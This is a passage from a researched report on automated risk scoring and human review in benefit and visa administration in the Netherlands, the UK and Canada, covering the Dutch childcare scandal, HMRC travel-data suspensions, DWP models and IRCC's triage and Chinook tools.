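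The courts gave parents little protection at first. The Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted full repayment for years, until October 2019, when it held that the law allowed officials to reclaim less. Before then, an official who demanded the whole sum was applying the law as the highest court understood it. An appeal could correct a factual mistake but was unlikely to help a parent who really had underpaid by €80.

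### Group investigations and the blacklist

Parents also came under investigation through their childcare providers. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team called CAF to find people who organised benefit fraud. A tip might concern a childminder with too many children, inconsistent working hours, or several parents' accounts opened from one internet address. Investigators then gathered information on all the parents connected with the provider. They asked for the parents' nationalities, including the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, and sorted the parents by nationality. Amnesty International reports that in one case a tip about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led to an investigation of all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

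The tax authority says the risk model did not choose these cases. CAF sometimes looked up the scores of parents already under investigation, to see whether many were high. The accounting firm PwC concluded in 2023 that sharing the model and its scores in this way had not directly led to cuts or stopped payments. Officials thus used an ordinary database query to single people out by nationality in CAF cases, and could have done so without the model.

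Parents who asked which document was missing or what they had done wrong often got no answer. Managers also had a reason to continue the fraud work, because the tax authority had to show that it recovered enough money to pay for itself. As early as 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families as disproportionately harsh.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. According to a press article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, being on the list raised a person's score in the childcare system. The article also cites an audit that found the authority had focused on people with "a non-Western appearance". The model therefore used human suspicions to score people, and the official who received the file could not see where the suspicion had come from.

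### The scandal without the model

Most of the damage would probably have happened without the model. Of the people it selected over childcare benefit from 2014 to 2019, 4,451 are recognised as victims, some of them provisionally. By June 2021, long before that count, 19,000 parents had received compensation. The model's childcare selections can therefore account for fewer than a quarter of the recognised victims, and the true share is lower because recognition continued after 2021. Some of the 4,451 may also have suffered their main losses through a CAF investigation. The count leaves out 2013, when records were incomplete, but one year is unlikely to reverse this conclusion.

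Without the model, Toeslagen would still have had to choose which files to review. One of its other methods was to check parents with high benefits, on the theory that large sums meant large risks. Because poor families receive the highest benefits, this method was also likely to select them. The agency's 2024 study compared files chosen this way with those the model had selected and found no sign that officials treated the model's files more harshly. For the model's files, officials telephoned somebody about the case slightly more often and sent more reminders. They did mark the model's applicants for special handling more often, though this seldom led to another review.

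That study deserves some caution. Toeslagen's own staff extracted the data, and although two professors checked the design, nobody judged whether the individual decisions were right. The comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable, so the conclusion rests mainly on the childcare files. The study can show that officials were about equally strict with both groups, but not whether they were too strict with both.

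The model did change who faced that strictness. The ministry found that parents with family incomes under €20,000, without partners, without Dutch nationality or with several children in childcare were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores. It accepted that this partly reflected who receives high benefits, and that it could not rule out bias in the model. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights analysed all childcare applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely to face checks, according to NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022). That figure covers several kinds of check, with larger gaps for some of them. The unequal selection, the delayed first payments and the cuts that followed unanswered letters are harms the model helped to cause, even where a reviewer handled the file like any other.

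### Whether human review failed

The reviewers could disagree with the model. They left the benefit unchanged in 30 per cent of cases and raised it in another 7 per cent, so more than a third of the families the model ranked as most suspect lost no money. Automation bias in its usual form is a poor explanation, because the reviewers never saw the score and so could not defer to it. They may still have assumed that each file had been sent to them for a good reason.

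Hiding the score was a sensible way to get an independent judgement of the file, because an official who reads that an applicant is poor, single and foreign may start looking for fraud. But it also left officials unable to tell parents what needed explaining, or to notice that files were reaching them partly because the applicants were not Dutch. If reviewers don't know why files were selected, someone else has to monitor the selection. The Ministerie van Financiën admits that staff evaluated the model's technical performance and yields but thought too little about its purpose and its output as a whole. They began to examine these in 2018, but did so properly only at the end of 2019, when the model was going out of use.

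Many officials who demanded repayments were correctly applying a harsh rule. More information about the score would not have helped the parent who was €80 short, because she had in fact underpaid and courts then read the law as requiring a ruinous repayment. Only someone with the power to soften the rule could have helped her. But no statute required Toeslagen to lose documents, skip reminders or infer gross negligence from the size of a debt. Those were choices about how to run the office, and more careful human review could have avoided much of the harm they caused.

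Human review therefore worked to some extent as a check on individual files, but hardly at all as a check on how files were selected or on the rule. Checking the selection and the rule was not the reviewers' job, so it seems unfair to say they failed at it. But it was also misleading for the government to cite their involvement as reassurance about the system.

### Investigations, fines and compensation

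Outside scrutiny came late, and Toeslagen made it harder. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. The head of Toeslagen admitted in April 2019 that its statements had been wrong or incomplete. The National Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the risk profiles in February 2018 and dropped it that December. Toeslagen stopped running the model in November 2019 because it needed the reviewers for a backlog of objections and complaints. It abolished the model in July 2020 because the model did not meet data protection law.

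That month the data protection authority found three violations: keeping the second nationalities of Dutch citizens, using nationality in the model, and using it to look for organised fraud. It called the last two discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 and €3.7 million in April 2022 over the blacklist. Prosecutors had decided by January 2021 not to open a criminal investigation.

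A parliamentary committee described the treatment of parents as an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the whole cabinet resigned the following month. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, also led the next cabinet. A second, broader inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. It found that the model lacked statistically relevant indicators and any correction for bias, and that its use had led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also criticised Toeslagen for confusing the risk of an incorrect application, which the model was meant to estimate, with the risk of fraud. The president of the lower house of parliament said in a speech accepting the report that checks and balances had not worked (Tweede Kamer, 2024). The inquiry warned that another such scandal could happen tomorrow, and an MP put this conclusion to the government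 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Stultiens*, 2024).

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud. By mid-2021, some 42,000 parents had come forward. Shifting political demands and complicated procedures soon caused problems for the scheme, and some families faced a wait of years. These early figures do not describe the position in 2026. Amnesty International objected that a fixed sum did nothing to redress discrimination by the model. In December 2024, more than four years after Toeslagen abolished the model, the government had still not decided whether it owed people anything for having been selected by it.

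## The United Kingdom: choosing whose benefits to check or stop

In autumn 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested they had left the country. About 14,400 of them turned out to be entitled to the money. HMRC maintains that staff, not software, made every decision to suspend. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) gives a similar assurance about the models it uses to choose which Universal Credit claimants to check.

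### Why a missing return flight looked like emigration

About 6.9 million families receive Child Benefit, which is broadly available to anyone who lives in the UK and is responsible for a child. HMRC may hear nothing from a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday, so it can go on paying parents who moved abroad years ago. To find these parents, HMRC sent claimants' names, addresses, birth dates and National Insurance numbers to the Home Office, which compared them with airline passenger data. The Home Office returned the details of people who seemed to have been away for 12 weeks or more, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

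Airlines send most of these data before departure, so they show only who intended to fly. The UK does not collect border records of people leaving, and its records of arrivals are not on the systems the Home Office uses to share data. A flight out with no flight back therefore looked like emigration. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who never travelled because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. Others flew out and came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel.

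A Northern Irish family could fly out from Belfast, return via Dublin and drive home across the open border, leaving only the outward flight on record. HMRC's chief executive told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants under enquiry were entitled to the benefit (Marks, 2026). That is 90 per cent, compared with about 60 per cent elsewhere.

The Home Office had warned HMRC that the travel data could not establish where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore first looked for UK wages in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct tax. This removed 527 of 4,183 people before HMRC contacted them. HMRC suspended payments to the other 3,656 and found 61 per cent ineligible, a higher rate than in its other Child Benefit checks. But the pilot still stopped payments to 1,411 people who were entitled to them.

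### The check that came too late

HMRC had planned to use experienced staff for the full rollout too, but they were not available in time. It used temporary staff instead, whom it considered too inexperienced to interpret PAYE records. At a workshop in May 2025, operations, policy and analytical staff moved the employment check to the end of the process. An internal audit later found that HMRC had put no single senior official in charge and had not formally assessed the risks.

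The period covered by the travel search also grew from 12 months to five years. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout began. The longer search put some parents under suspicion because of an absence before the child they were claiming for was born.

HMRC suspended the payment and then sent a letter giving the parent a month to prove UK residence. For people who had apparently gone to countries in the European Economic Area, the letter was 14 pages long and had more than 70 questions. HMRC asked for return tickets, bank statements, a school letter and a summary from the family doctor. Meanwhile, a parent of two would go without £44.95 a week at 2026–27 rates.

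HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because each suspension relied on "a manual intervention by HMRC staff". This seems a weak safeguard, and the human decisions look close to nominal, because the staff had not been trained to read the record most likely to show that a claimant still worked in the UK. HMRC also opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, although it had known since around the middle of the month that something was wrong.

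After HMRC trained the new staff to do a simplified employment check, they restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, equivalent to about 37 per cent of the people eventually found eligible. Doing this check before suspending payments would therefore still have left some 9,000 entitled claimants without money, including people who were self-employed or had no job. They would have kept their payments only if HMRC had waited for an answer before suspending them.

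### How many parents were entitled

The first figures given to MPs were wrong. In January 2026 PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reported HMRC's statement that payments had resumed for 17,048 of the 23,794 claimants. HMRC corrected its data in March because it had mistakenly included cases it screened at the start but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The rounded figures below come from the September letter.

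| Position at end of month | Confirmed eligible | Found ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 (to 27 July) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

HMRC made most of its findings of ineligibility in January and February. Its procedure was to end the benefit of anyone who did not reply, so the 9,300 may include people who never answered as well as people who had emigrated. The total fell by about 300 between March and July as claimants asked HMRC to reconsider. Some ineligible people may also have kept the benefit, because from late October HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents.

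HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October, apologised, and backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It puts the savings from the exercise at £60 million.

The scheme restarted in March 2026. Staff now check employment first, the travel data now cover ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC now excludes Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland. Parents now have at least a month to reply before their payments stop. By late July, HMRC had closed about 650 of almost 4,100 new enquiries and found nearly half of those claimants ineligible. The data still flag many entitled parents, but those who reply in time should keep receiving payments while HMRC decides. Marks expects the scheme to save less than the £350 million first forecast, and HMRC is considering a longer search period to make up some of the difference.

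### The Universal Credit advances model

When the DWP's Advances Model flags a request for an early payment, the department mixes it with requests from a randomly selected control group before sending it to staff, according to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model's entry in the UK's transparency register. The official sees no risk score and does not know that a model referred the case, so, like the Dutch reviewers, she can judge the request without deferring to a score. The control group also lets the department look for fraud among people the model did not flag, which the visa office in the invented example never did.

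The department says the model is about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection. That can still leave many false positives. If 5 per cent of randomly chosen requests were fraudulent, for instance, about 15 per cent of flagged requests would be, and the other 85 per cent would be false positives.

A fairness assessment with the same title, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model flagged each group with how often staff refused the flagged requests. The model was more likely to flag claimants under 35 than those aged 35 to 44, and staff were also more likely to refuse the younger group's flagged requests. The model flagged some older groups more often too, but staff refused a smaller share of their flagged requests. It also flagged people who were not UK nationals more often than UK nationals,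 while staff refused flagged requests from both groups at about the same rate.

The results for older claimants are the clearer sign of a fault, because a flag was less reliable for that group. By contrast, suppose the model flags 50 of every 1,000 requests from UK nationals and 100 of every 1,000 from other people, and staff refuse 30 per cent of the flagged requests in each group. A flag would then be equally reliable for both groups, but staff would clear 35 UK nationals and 70 others, so honest foreign claimants would be about twice as likely to face a needless check.

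The assessment treats a flag as correct if an official refused the payment. A wrongful refusal therefore counts as a correct flag and could influence later flags once the department retrains the model. Too few of the flagged claimants had answered the department's equality questions for the assessment to test for differences by race or disability. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could test.

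The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, but said it would retrain the model to reduce the disparities in age and nationality. It also showed classified information to the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects EU citizens' rights in the UK. IMA (2026) accepted the department's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This makes the model different from the Dutch one, but it may still flag foreign nationals more often because other details of a claim are more common among them. Outsiders cannot check this, because the model's design and data are withheld from the transparency record.

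The department regards the harm to honest claimants as small. Flagged requests that staff approve take a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. But half of these claimants wait longer than the median, and the figure excludes anyone staff refuse by mistake. Those people can apply again, and the refusal does not decide their main claim, but they requested the advance because they needed money before their first regular payment.

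### Choosing claims for review

The DWP also re-examines Universal Credit claims that it is already paying. It began these Targeted Case Reviews in 2022, and its own staff and those of an outside company had completed more than a million by March 2025, according to DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025). In 2026 the department confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model on live claims to help choose which to review.

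The department's case, as IBTimes UK reports it, is that staff will decide every claim and that the reviews have saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments. That figure supports the reviews, but the savings can't be credited to the model, which is still being trialled. Sarah Healey, the department's top official, said the department would consider alternatives if the model performed badly.

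The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that studies the reviews, objects that earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older, disabled and non-UK claimants, and that a model trained on past data could repeat this. It also says claimants often do not understand why they are under review. In *Targeted case reviews*, the lab's Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023) accepted that the government has a legitimate interest in reducing errors, but doubted that it could easily do so on this scale without harming people who depend on benefits.

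The group's best-known figure is that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error. If that rate held for a million reviews, claimants would go through 790,000 that found no error. The figure is not a fraud rate, because errors include honest mistakes. It also cannot be compared directly with the department's overall rate of 9.7 per cent for fraud and error in Universal Credit, which measures money rather than claims.

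The 21 per cent figure also doesn't show whether targeting works, because it would have to be compared with a random sample from the same period, judged by the same standard. Tech Monitor's *DWP’s fraud and error checking AI still displaying signs of bias* reports that an MP complained in 2023 that the reviews were finding errors in 30 per cent of cases, no more than random sampling did. The official in charge replied that AI could achieve a "higher hit rate".

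The best argument for the new model is that it could reduce needless reviews. If better selection doubled the share of reviews that find an error from 21 to 42 per cent, the department could find the same 210,000 errors with 500,000 reviews instead of a million, and the number of reviews that found nothing would drop from 790,000 to 290,000. Most claimants would gain, though the remaining needless reviews could fall more heavily on older or foreign claimants. Outsiders could judge whether that was happening only if the department published results by group, alongside a random comparison.

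### What a correct claimant can lose

Under a Targeted Case Review, claimants have 14 days to provide evidence, sometimes documents that are years old, and may lose the benefit if they do not, according to Polish Express' *Inwazyjne kontrole osób na zasiłkach i emerytów. Nowe uprawnienia DWP*. Jed Meers of the Administrative Fairness Lab says that most will turn out to have been paid the right amount, but only after weeks of stress and fear of losing income. The first empirical study of the scheme, by Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, draws on interviews with 22 claimants. These interviews can show how a review causes harm but not how often, so it remains uncertain how common severe distress is.

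Appeals do little for people whose payments are delayed but eventually made. Claimants can appeal against the DWP's payment decisions on advances, but the DWP has no separate process for challenging the model's selection. A claimant who gets her advance late has no refusal to appeal against, and the official who approved it can't tell her why the request was flagged. Backdated Child Benefit replaced the missing payments, but it could not undo a missed bill or the worry of having to prove that a family still lived in the UK.

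The department says it must keep some selection criteria secret to protect the benefit system. The concern is reasonable, since detailed criteria could help people evade checks, but the department could still give claimants a general reason for a review. The Administrative Fairness Lab also wants the department to review each claimant no more than once a year and to ask for fewer documents. These changes would help people whose claims are correct, whoever makes the final decision.

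The DWP has issued its first notice requiring banks to flag accounts that may break benefit rules. In *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive*, it says that a flag does not indicate wrongdoing. The DWP is also considering using the Home Office travel data that HMRC used. HMRC also knew that those data proved nothing by themselves, but it stopped payments before parents could explain.

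## Canada: visa applications sorted and summarised before an officer decides

HMRC used travel data to stop people's payments, whereas Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) says its visa software can only work in an applicant's favour. The software approves part of some visitor visa applications, and officers make every refusal. An officer can still refuse someone after a hurried look at the file, and Canadian judges have repeatedly faulted refusals that did not deal with the applicant's evidence.

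IRCC uses two separate tools. A triage system sorts applications for visitor visas, officially called temporary resident visas, before an officer opens them, and this settles which route each application takes. Chinook, a program built on Microsoft Excel, displays information from the files and offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which affects how the officer reads an application and explains the result.

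### How the triage system sorts visitor visas

IRCC began triage in 2018 with a pilot on online applications from China, described in its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. In January 2022 it extended the system to all visitor visa applications made outside Canada. IRCC (2022) promised in its announcement that the system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications".

A visitor must be both eligible and admissible. Eligibility includes whether she is likely to leave at the end of her stay, and admissibility concerns grounds for keeping someone out, such as a criminal record or false statements. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the system looks for routine applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years, and can automatically find these applicants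 eligible. An officer then checks admissibility, makes the final decision, and can reconsider eligibility if something in the file casts doubt on it. The system sorts the remaining applications by complexity and assigns them to officers.

The model is a decision tree, a series of questions about an application in which each answer determines the next question or a result. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a University of Toronto study, describes its design using IRCC's own risk assessment and a review by the National Research Council, a government research body. Refusals made up a fairly small share of the data, which made it harder to train a useful model. If officers had approved 90 of every 100 past applications, for instance, a model that approved everybody would still be right 90 per cent of the time. The designers therefore left some approvals out of the training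 data so that refusals counted for more.

The reviewers praised the decision tree as transparent and endorsed retraining it every three months, but suggested trying more complex models, including neural networks. IRCC kept the tree because its workings are easier to explain.

Officers do not learn the triage rules or see the system's analysis of a file, so, like the Dutch reviewers and the DWP staff who handle advances, they have no score to defer to. They may still suspect that a file is weak when the software has not approved it. IRCC seems aware of this risk, since its *Question Period Note*, a briefing for ministers, says the department trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

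A system that can approve applicants but not refuse them may still treat groups unequally. Suppose 1,000 people who have visited Canada before and 1,000 first-time visitors all qualify for a visa, and officers wrongly refuse 5 per cent of the applicants they assess. If the software finds 600 of the returning visitors and 100 of the first-time visitors eligible, officers will assess the other 400 and 900. They will wrongly refuse 20 returning visitors and 45 first-time visitors. Without the software, they would wrongly refuse 50 in each group. Both groups therefore benefit, but first-time visitors are more than twice as likely as returning visitors to be wrongly refused.

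### Why IRCC rated the system level 2

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, sets rules for software that federal departments use to make or support decisions about people. It applies even where an officer makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Saying that a tool only allocates cases, as a British department can in answer to criticism, would not exempt IRCC from these rules.

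The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before putting a system into use. The department must also update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functions change. The assessment gives weighted points for answers about the system's design, data, type of decision and likely effects. The score places the system at one of four impact levels, from little to very high.

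A system's level determines which safeguards the department needs. A level 1 system can make decisions without direct human involvement and needs no outside review or advance notice, according to one agency's published form, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. From level 2 upwards, at least one expert must review the system, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Level 2 is for systems with moderate, reversible effects. Das and colleagues list its other requirements, including quarterly reviews, basic bias tests, and ways for staff to override the system and for applicants to seek a remedy. Carrying out these measures does not lower a system's level.

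IRCC's assessment put visitor visa triage at level 2. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact" because the software only sorts applications and makes positive findings, in line with the law. Its claim that the system is fairly safe therefore depends partly on officers making all the refusals.

That reasoning is sound if the only question is whether the program itself can refuse a visa. It leaves out applicants who aren't approved automatically, who may wait longer and whose cases an officer may get wrong. An assessment would capture these harms better if it compared waiting times and refusal rates for the different groups of applicants before and after triage began.

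The National Research Council carried out the outside review in 2018, before the Directive existed and more than three years before IRCC extended triage to all overseas applications. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the public record for the system, acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the Directive requires departments to consider.

Outsiders can check little of the rest. The assessment has 65 questions about risk, but only nine require a long explanation, and IRCC has not published many of the documents it cites on bias tests and data quality. The published answers refer to tests for gender bias but contain little about nationality or wealth, the characteristics applicants ask about most.

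### What applicants can find out

Applicants do not see how the system sorted their files. Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer quoted in Jagannathan's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, says they have no formal way to challenge a triage classification. The records they can obtain do not clearly show whether triage played a part. IRCC replies that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask it to reconsider.

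To find out how applicants cope with this, Das and colleagues compared the official documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration. They collected the posts in September 2025, and the oldest dated from June 2021. They used software to group the posts into 42 topics, then closely read the roughly 160 posts (about 5 per cent) in the three topics specifically about visitor visas.

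They describe three asymmetries between the official account of the system and applicants' experience of it. The epistemic asymmetry is that IRCC's staff can follow the decision tree, while applicants have to guess what would satisfy an officer by comparing bank balances and family ties. One forum user described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having C$1,500 for his time in Canada, but the officer refused him for insufficient assets, and the user asked the forum, "Is this not enough?"

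The researchers use "jurisdictional asymmetry" to mean that applicants are subject to the same formal rules but are in very different positions. People on the forums asked whether their passport, the visa office or an earlier American visa would affect the result, whereas IRCC presents the system as uniform. The temporal-relational asymmetry concerns waiting. IRCC treats the effects of triage as moderate and reversible, but a delay can make someone miss a wedding or a job. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November. IRCC had already refused them once, and she worried that another refusal would harm their future chances.

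The evidence for the difference in knowledge is strong because it comes from the official documents as well as the posts. The evidence on nationality is weaker because the posts show only that people ask whether their passport matters, not that it does. The posts also cannot show that triage caused long waits. Triage may have shortened the average wait, although Das and colleagues point out that applicants with routine files would gain the most.

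The researchers do not claim that the posts represent public opinion. Deleted posts are missing, and people who got a visa quickly probably had less reason to write. Users rarely mentioned the software and could not know what it had done with their files. Some of their complaints, such as those about vague refusal letters, concern work that officers do after triage, perhaps with Chinook.

Study permit decisions give another reason to look into nationality. Jagannathan reports that a parliamentary committee investigated low approval rates among French-speaking Africans in 2022 and concluded that racial bias was a factor. Their approval rate had fallen to 27 per cent at its lowest. By 2023 it was 34 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for English-speaking Africans. Study permits are different from visitor visas, so these figures are not direct evidence about the triage system. But no comparable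 independent review has examined whether that system produces similarly uneven results.

### What Chinook shows the officer

IRCC developed Chinook in 2018 to cope with growing numbers of applications for temporary stays, including visits, study and work. It takes information from the department's main case system and arranges it in a spreadsheet, with columns for details such as age and marital status. Officers can open the applicant's documents while using it. Another part of the program supplies ready-made reasons for refusal, which officers can adapt to each case.

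The department says that Chinook does not use artificial intelligence and does not make or recommend decisions, and the court evidence supports this. Unlike the British tool that summarises asylum cases, Chinook displays existing data without rewriting them. Even so, the display could influence an officer who is short of time. For example, the spreadsheet may show that an applicant is single and self-employed, while her letter explaining why she will return home is in a separate document that the officer has to open. The ready-made reasons then let him finish a refusal without writing anything about the letter.

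How often this happens is uncertain. Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, an immigration lawyer, told Jagannathan that, judging by internal figures, officers appear to spend less than two minutes reviewing each temporary residence application. She has represented clients who challenged Chinook, and the department disputed a similar estimate of review time in one of her cases. If the figure is right, officers would struggle to read a bank statement, a study plan and an employer's letter carefully, whether or not they used a spreadsheet.

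### Early challenges in the Federal Court

People refused a visa can ask the Federal Court for judicial review. Under *Vavilov*, a 2019 Supreme Court of Canada ruling, a decision must be justified, transparent and intelligible. Judges look at the reasons the officer gave and the evidence the officer had.

Several applicants have argued that Chinook made their refusals unlawful. Karas and Asadi's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026) traces the main cases. In *Haghshenas*, a work permit applicant claimed that IRCC had used artificial intelligence, through Chinook, to reach its decision. Justice Brown rejected the argument because the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. He also held that the use of artificial intelligence does not determine whether a decision is reasonable.

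The Federal Court (2023) took a similar approach in *Raja*. Afzal Raja, a restaurant owner from Iran, wanted to open a Pakistani restaurant in a small Ontario town. He argued that Chinook let officers process many applications at once and write notes in a fraction of the usual time, so the officer could not have assessed his properly. Justice Ahmed dismissed the case because Raja had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to overlook anything important. The officer had made one factual mistake, missing that company documents listed Raja as a director, but the judge considered it minor because the refusal also rested on other grounds, including doubts about the restaurant's sales estimates.

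Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. In *Safarian*, the officer's notes on a study permit application were mostly standard text that appeared to come from Chinook. Justice Grammond said that standard text is not automatically improper, but the court must be able to see that the officer thought about the particular case. He found the reasons illogical and set the refusal aside.

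In *Khosravi*, the same judge found that an officer had not properly considered a student's explanation of her study plan and change of career. IRCC had processed her application with Chinook, though he did not find that the program had caused the mistake. He added that if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of an application, the resulting decision may be unreasonable.

### *Mehrara* and the deleted records

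*Mehrara*, decided in October 2024, contains the fullest examination of Chinook. Fatemah Mehrara, a 38-year-old Iranian with a background in chemical engineering, had run a production business that shut down during the Covid-19 pandemic. She wanted to do a master's degree in management in Canada and then build a profitable business. Her son applied to go with her, and her husband would stay in Iran.

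The officer refused both applications. She reasoned that Mehrara's ties to Iran would be weaker because her son was travelling with her, and said it was unclear why a self-employed person would choose to study. The Federal Court (2024) found both reasons inadequate. The officer had not explained why travelling with a son would matter more than leaving a husband behind. She had also doubted the study plan's logic without addressing Mehrara's detailed account of the skills she needed. Justice Battista set the refusals aside and sent the applications to a different officer.

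Courts presume that an official has considered all the evidence, since otherwise every decision would have to discuss every document. Mehrara's lawyers had also argued that this presumption should not apply to cases processed with Chinook, because the officer may have seen only a summary. The judge kept the presumption but said that applicants should not find it hard to rebut where important evidence is involved. If the reasons do not analyse such evidence, that is enough to show that the officer did not consider it.

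This approach worked for Mehrara because the gap between her study plan and the officer's reasons was obvious. It would help an applicant less if the officer read only the spreadsheet and gave a plausible reason that no major document contradicted. The court would presume that the officer had read the rest of the file, and the applicant would have little evidence to prove otherwise.

Every day, IRCC deletes the material that Chinook generates, including the spreadsheets and officers' working notes, which a user manual compares to sticky notes. Mehrara's lawyers did not file the usual request for missing documents because there was nothing left to produce. The judge held that the court did not need the material in her case because the officer's reasons showed the mistake. But he warned that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice", and that the missing material might matter in other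 cases, particularly those with risk indicators.

Chinook can display warnings called risk indicators, which originate outside it. According to evidence from Mehrara's side, a separate program scans temporary residence applications for patterns that IRCC associates with fraud, false statements or likely asylum claims. A risk assessment officer decides whether to investigate, and the results go to the officer handling the application. The judge accepted that this could introduce bias, though the evidence also described a check between the program's findings and the warnings in Chinook. Mehrara's file had no risk indicator, and the officer who handled it testified that she did not know what risk indicators were.

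Karas (2026) notes in *AI and accountability* that applicants must show how a tool affected their case but often lack the information to do so. Keeping the spreadsheet and notes until the deadline for a legal challenge had passed would at least let a court see what the officer saw.

### Why the court's caseload grew

About 6,400 immigration cases reached the Federal Court in 2020, in line with the previous decade. The number rose to 9,700 in 2021 and more than 28,000 in 2025, according to Global News. About 6,600 more followed in the first quarter of 2026, a slightly slower pace than in 2025. Most are not refugee cases.

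Some immigration lawyers attribute part of the increase to technology. Jacqueline Bonisteel says that officers used to show some sign that they had engaged with the evidence, but that most refusals now contain "canned lines". Nalini Reddy says IRCC refused one of her clients a visitor visa because the woman's family ties in Canada suggested she would overstay. The woman's partner was Canadian, but her children, other family and friends were all in the Philippines.

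IRCC rejects this explanation. It says it has received more applications than it has places for and has made record numbers of decisions, which would lead to more challenges even if the quality of decisions stayed the same. Paul Crampton, the court's former chief justice, also linked the surge to the growing number of people seeking to come to Canada. Bonisteel accepts that demand and tighter limits on immigration could explain part of the surge.

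IRCC had Chinook in 2018 and the caseload was still normal in 2020, which suggests that introducing the program was not enough to cause the surge, though its wider use could have contributed later. The number of challenges per refusal would be a better guide than the total number of challenges. If refusals also grew more than fourfold between 2020 and 2025, higher volumes could explain the whole increase. If they only doubled, refused applicants became more than twice as likely to go to court, and poorer reasons for refusal would be one possible explanation.

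Winning in court may not resolve an applicant's case. Andrew Koltun, another lawyer, says that an Afghan client won a judicial review because an officer had not looked at all the evidence. The second decision copied the first one's reasons and repeated the mistake. The client went back to court and, after more than a year and a half, still had no hearing date.

### Invented job duties and an invented quotation

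In March 2026 the *Toronto Star* reported a refusal that involved generative AI, software that writes text. Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing, was a researcher at McMaster University when she applied for permanent residence. IRCC refused her application in February on the grounds that her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she claimed. The refusal letter described her as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, which she had never done or claimed to do.

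A notice in the letter said that generative AI had supported the processing of her application, that an officer had verified all the generated content, and that the AI had not made or recommended the decision. These details come from *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post by haroldbasset on the technology site Slashdot that quotes the *Star*. IRCC maintained that a human had made the decision. It reopened the file after her lawyer asked it to reconsider, according to Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026). That article calls her Nigerian in its headline and first sentence but later says she is from France.

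Her lawyer believes the software invented the job description. That is plausible, but nobody has publicly established the cause, and another applicant's details could have ended up in her file. Either way, an officer who compared the letter with her application should have noticed that she was a scientist and did not build robot panels, so the promised verification either failed or did not take place.

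The case also seems hard to reconcile with IRCC's briefing for ministers, which says the department does not allow generative AI "in support of decision-making on client applications". The department may distinguish between processing an application and deciding it, but that distinction would have done little to help Adé, because the decision relied on a false description of her work.

A false statement in an official decision does not prove that software wrote it. On 3 November 2026 the Federal Court ruled on a refugee tribunal's decision to strip a man named Horvath of his refugee status. The tribunal had quoted a Federal Court judgment as saying that Canadian courts consistently treat criminal harassment as a serious crime. *Adjudicator relied on 'phantom' citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that no such judgment exists.

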